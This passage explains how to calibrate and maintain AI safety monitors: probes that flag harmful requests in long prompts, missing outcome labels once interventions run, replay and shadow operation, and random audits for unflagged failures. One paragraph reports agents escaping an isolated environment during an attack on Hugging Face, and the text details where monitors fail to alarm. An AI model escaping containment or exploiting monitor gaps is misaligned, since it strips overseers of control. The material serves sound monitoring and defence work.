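| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Maximum (worst of several versions) | 9.5% | 0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest average in any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

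Averaging token scores dilutes the score of a harmful request when a million tokens of code surround it. Taking the maximum instead raises more false alarms on long prompts, because a long harmless prompt has many more chances to contain one high-scoring token. A separate threshold for long prompts might prevent some of these errors, but how many can't be estimated from error rates at a single threshold.

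Adding long prompts to the training data cut the weighted-average probe's miss rate on long prompts from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. The window probe did nearly as well on long prompts after training only on short ones. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs a suitable design and diverse training data to work across different kinds of input.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

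Once the intervention is on, the team loses some of the labels it needs to check the threshold. If the system withholds an answer, no user acts on it and reports back. If it undoes a step, nobody finds out whether the original step would have worked. The logs then record what happens without intervention only for cases below the threshold, which are the safest.

Withholding the intervention on a small random share of flagged tasks recovers the missing information. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month and the alarm goes off on 2,000. For a random 5% of those 2,000, the system records the first alarm but doesn't intervene then or later in the task. Of these 100 tasks, 60 succeed, so about 60% of flagged tasks would have succeeded without intervention. Of the other 1,900, where the system intervened, 1,102 succeed, or 58%.

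The intervention therefore seems to achieve nothing, although the difference of 2 points has a margin of error of about 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, the team would need about 800 tasks without the intervention, which would take eight months. Because each task runs only once, this comparison shows only the net effect, whereas the paired test before launch also counted recoveries and disruptions separately.

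Such exceptions are unsafe when a failure can do serious or irreversible harm, because the system would be letting through the cases with the highest risk scores. A hospital shouldn't release a random 5% of the drug doses that its system has flagged. Three other methods can replace part of the information:

- **Review of withheld outputs.** People label a random sample of the withheld answers without releasing them. This works for finished answers, but a reviewer can't know what an agent would have done after the point where the system stopped it.
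- **Replay.** The team restores a saved state in an isolated copy of the environment and lets the agent continue without the intervention. The copy may differ from the real environment, for instance if the task depends on another person's reply. A simpler version runs old records through a new monitor, which shows when an alarm would have gone off but not whether the response would have worked. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI did this with records of an attack by its agents on the software platform Hugging Face, and that the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their isolated environment.
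- **Shadow operation.** The system records alarms but doesn't act on them. This reveals the outcome of every flagged case, but it exposes users to the same errors as having no intervention. It is suitable before launch, or while people still check every output.

Shadow operation can also test a new threshold while the old one stays in force. This works better when the new threshold would trigger more often, because the additional cases currently pass without intervention and the team can see their outcomes. If the new threshold would trigger less often, the system is still intervening on the cases it would let through, so the team needs one of the other methods to find out how those cases would have ended.

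### Errors that raise no alarm

Reviewing flagged cases can't reveal how many failures pass without an alarm. Suppose the team checks a random 200 of a month's 8,000 unflagged tasks and finds 20 failures. The estimated failure rate is 10% (95% upper bound about 14%), or about 800 missed failures that month. The random exceptions suggest another 800 failures among the 2,000 flagged tasks, so the alarm catches only about half of all failures.

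The sample has to be random, because user complaints would mostly contain errors that users can recognise. In October 2026, according to NDTV Profit, OpenAI said it gives further review to a random 5% of the activity that its first layer of misbehaviour monitoring doesn't flag.

### What to track

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate | A shift in scores across the threshold | Errors with low scores, and changes that cancel out |
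| Score distribution | A shift of scale, even away from the threshold | More errors at the same scores |
| Accepted-error rate from random audits | Errors that pass without an alarm | Rare errors, recent changes, and harm from the intervention itself |
| Task success | A change in the result of the whole system | The cause, and any loss that easier tasks offset |
| Reviewer load | Queues, delays and too little time per case | Careless approvals, and errors that never reach a reviewer |

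A change in the score distribution doesn't always matter. Shire and Kim tried a standard statistical test for such changes, and it gave a warning in nearly half of the cases where the false alarm rate had stayed within a factor of two. It is more informative to compare the false alarm rate on known correct outputs before and after a change.

The alarm rate can also stay the same while the system gets worse. Suppose the 100 invented outputs with a threshold of 0.4 are answers about a shop's refund policy. The shop shortens the refund period, but nobody updates the documents the assistant uses. The assistant gives the same answers with the same scores, but six that used to be correct are now wrong.

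| Signal | Answers | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 42 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

The alarm rate is 30% before and after, and the score distribution has not changed. Reviewers still receive 30 answers and find 14 errors among them. But 12 of the 70 accepted answers are now wrong instead of 6, so the accepted-error rate has doubled from 8.6% to 17.1%.

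A random audit can detect this doubling of the error rate, provided the auditors use the new policy. If the team checks 100 accepted answers and investigates whenever at least 14 are wrong, it has an 83% chance of detecting the change. If the error rate had not changed, the same rule would lead to an unnecessary investigation about 5% of the time.

In this case a stricter threshold isn't a good remedy. Lowering it to 0.2 would send 58 answers to reviewers instead of 30, and 5 of the remaining 42, or 12%, would still be wrong. The shop needs to update the documents and then check the threshold again, because the assistant's new answers will have new scores.
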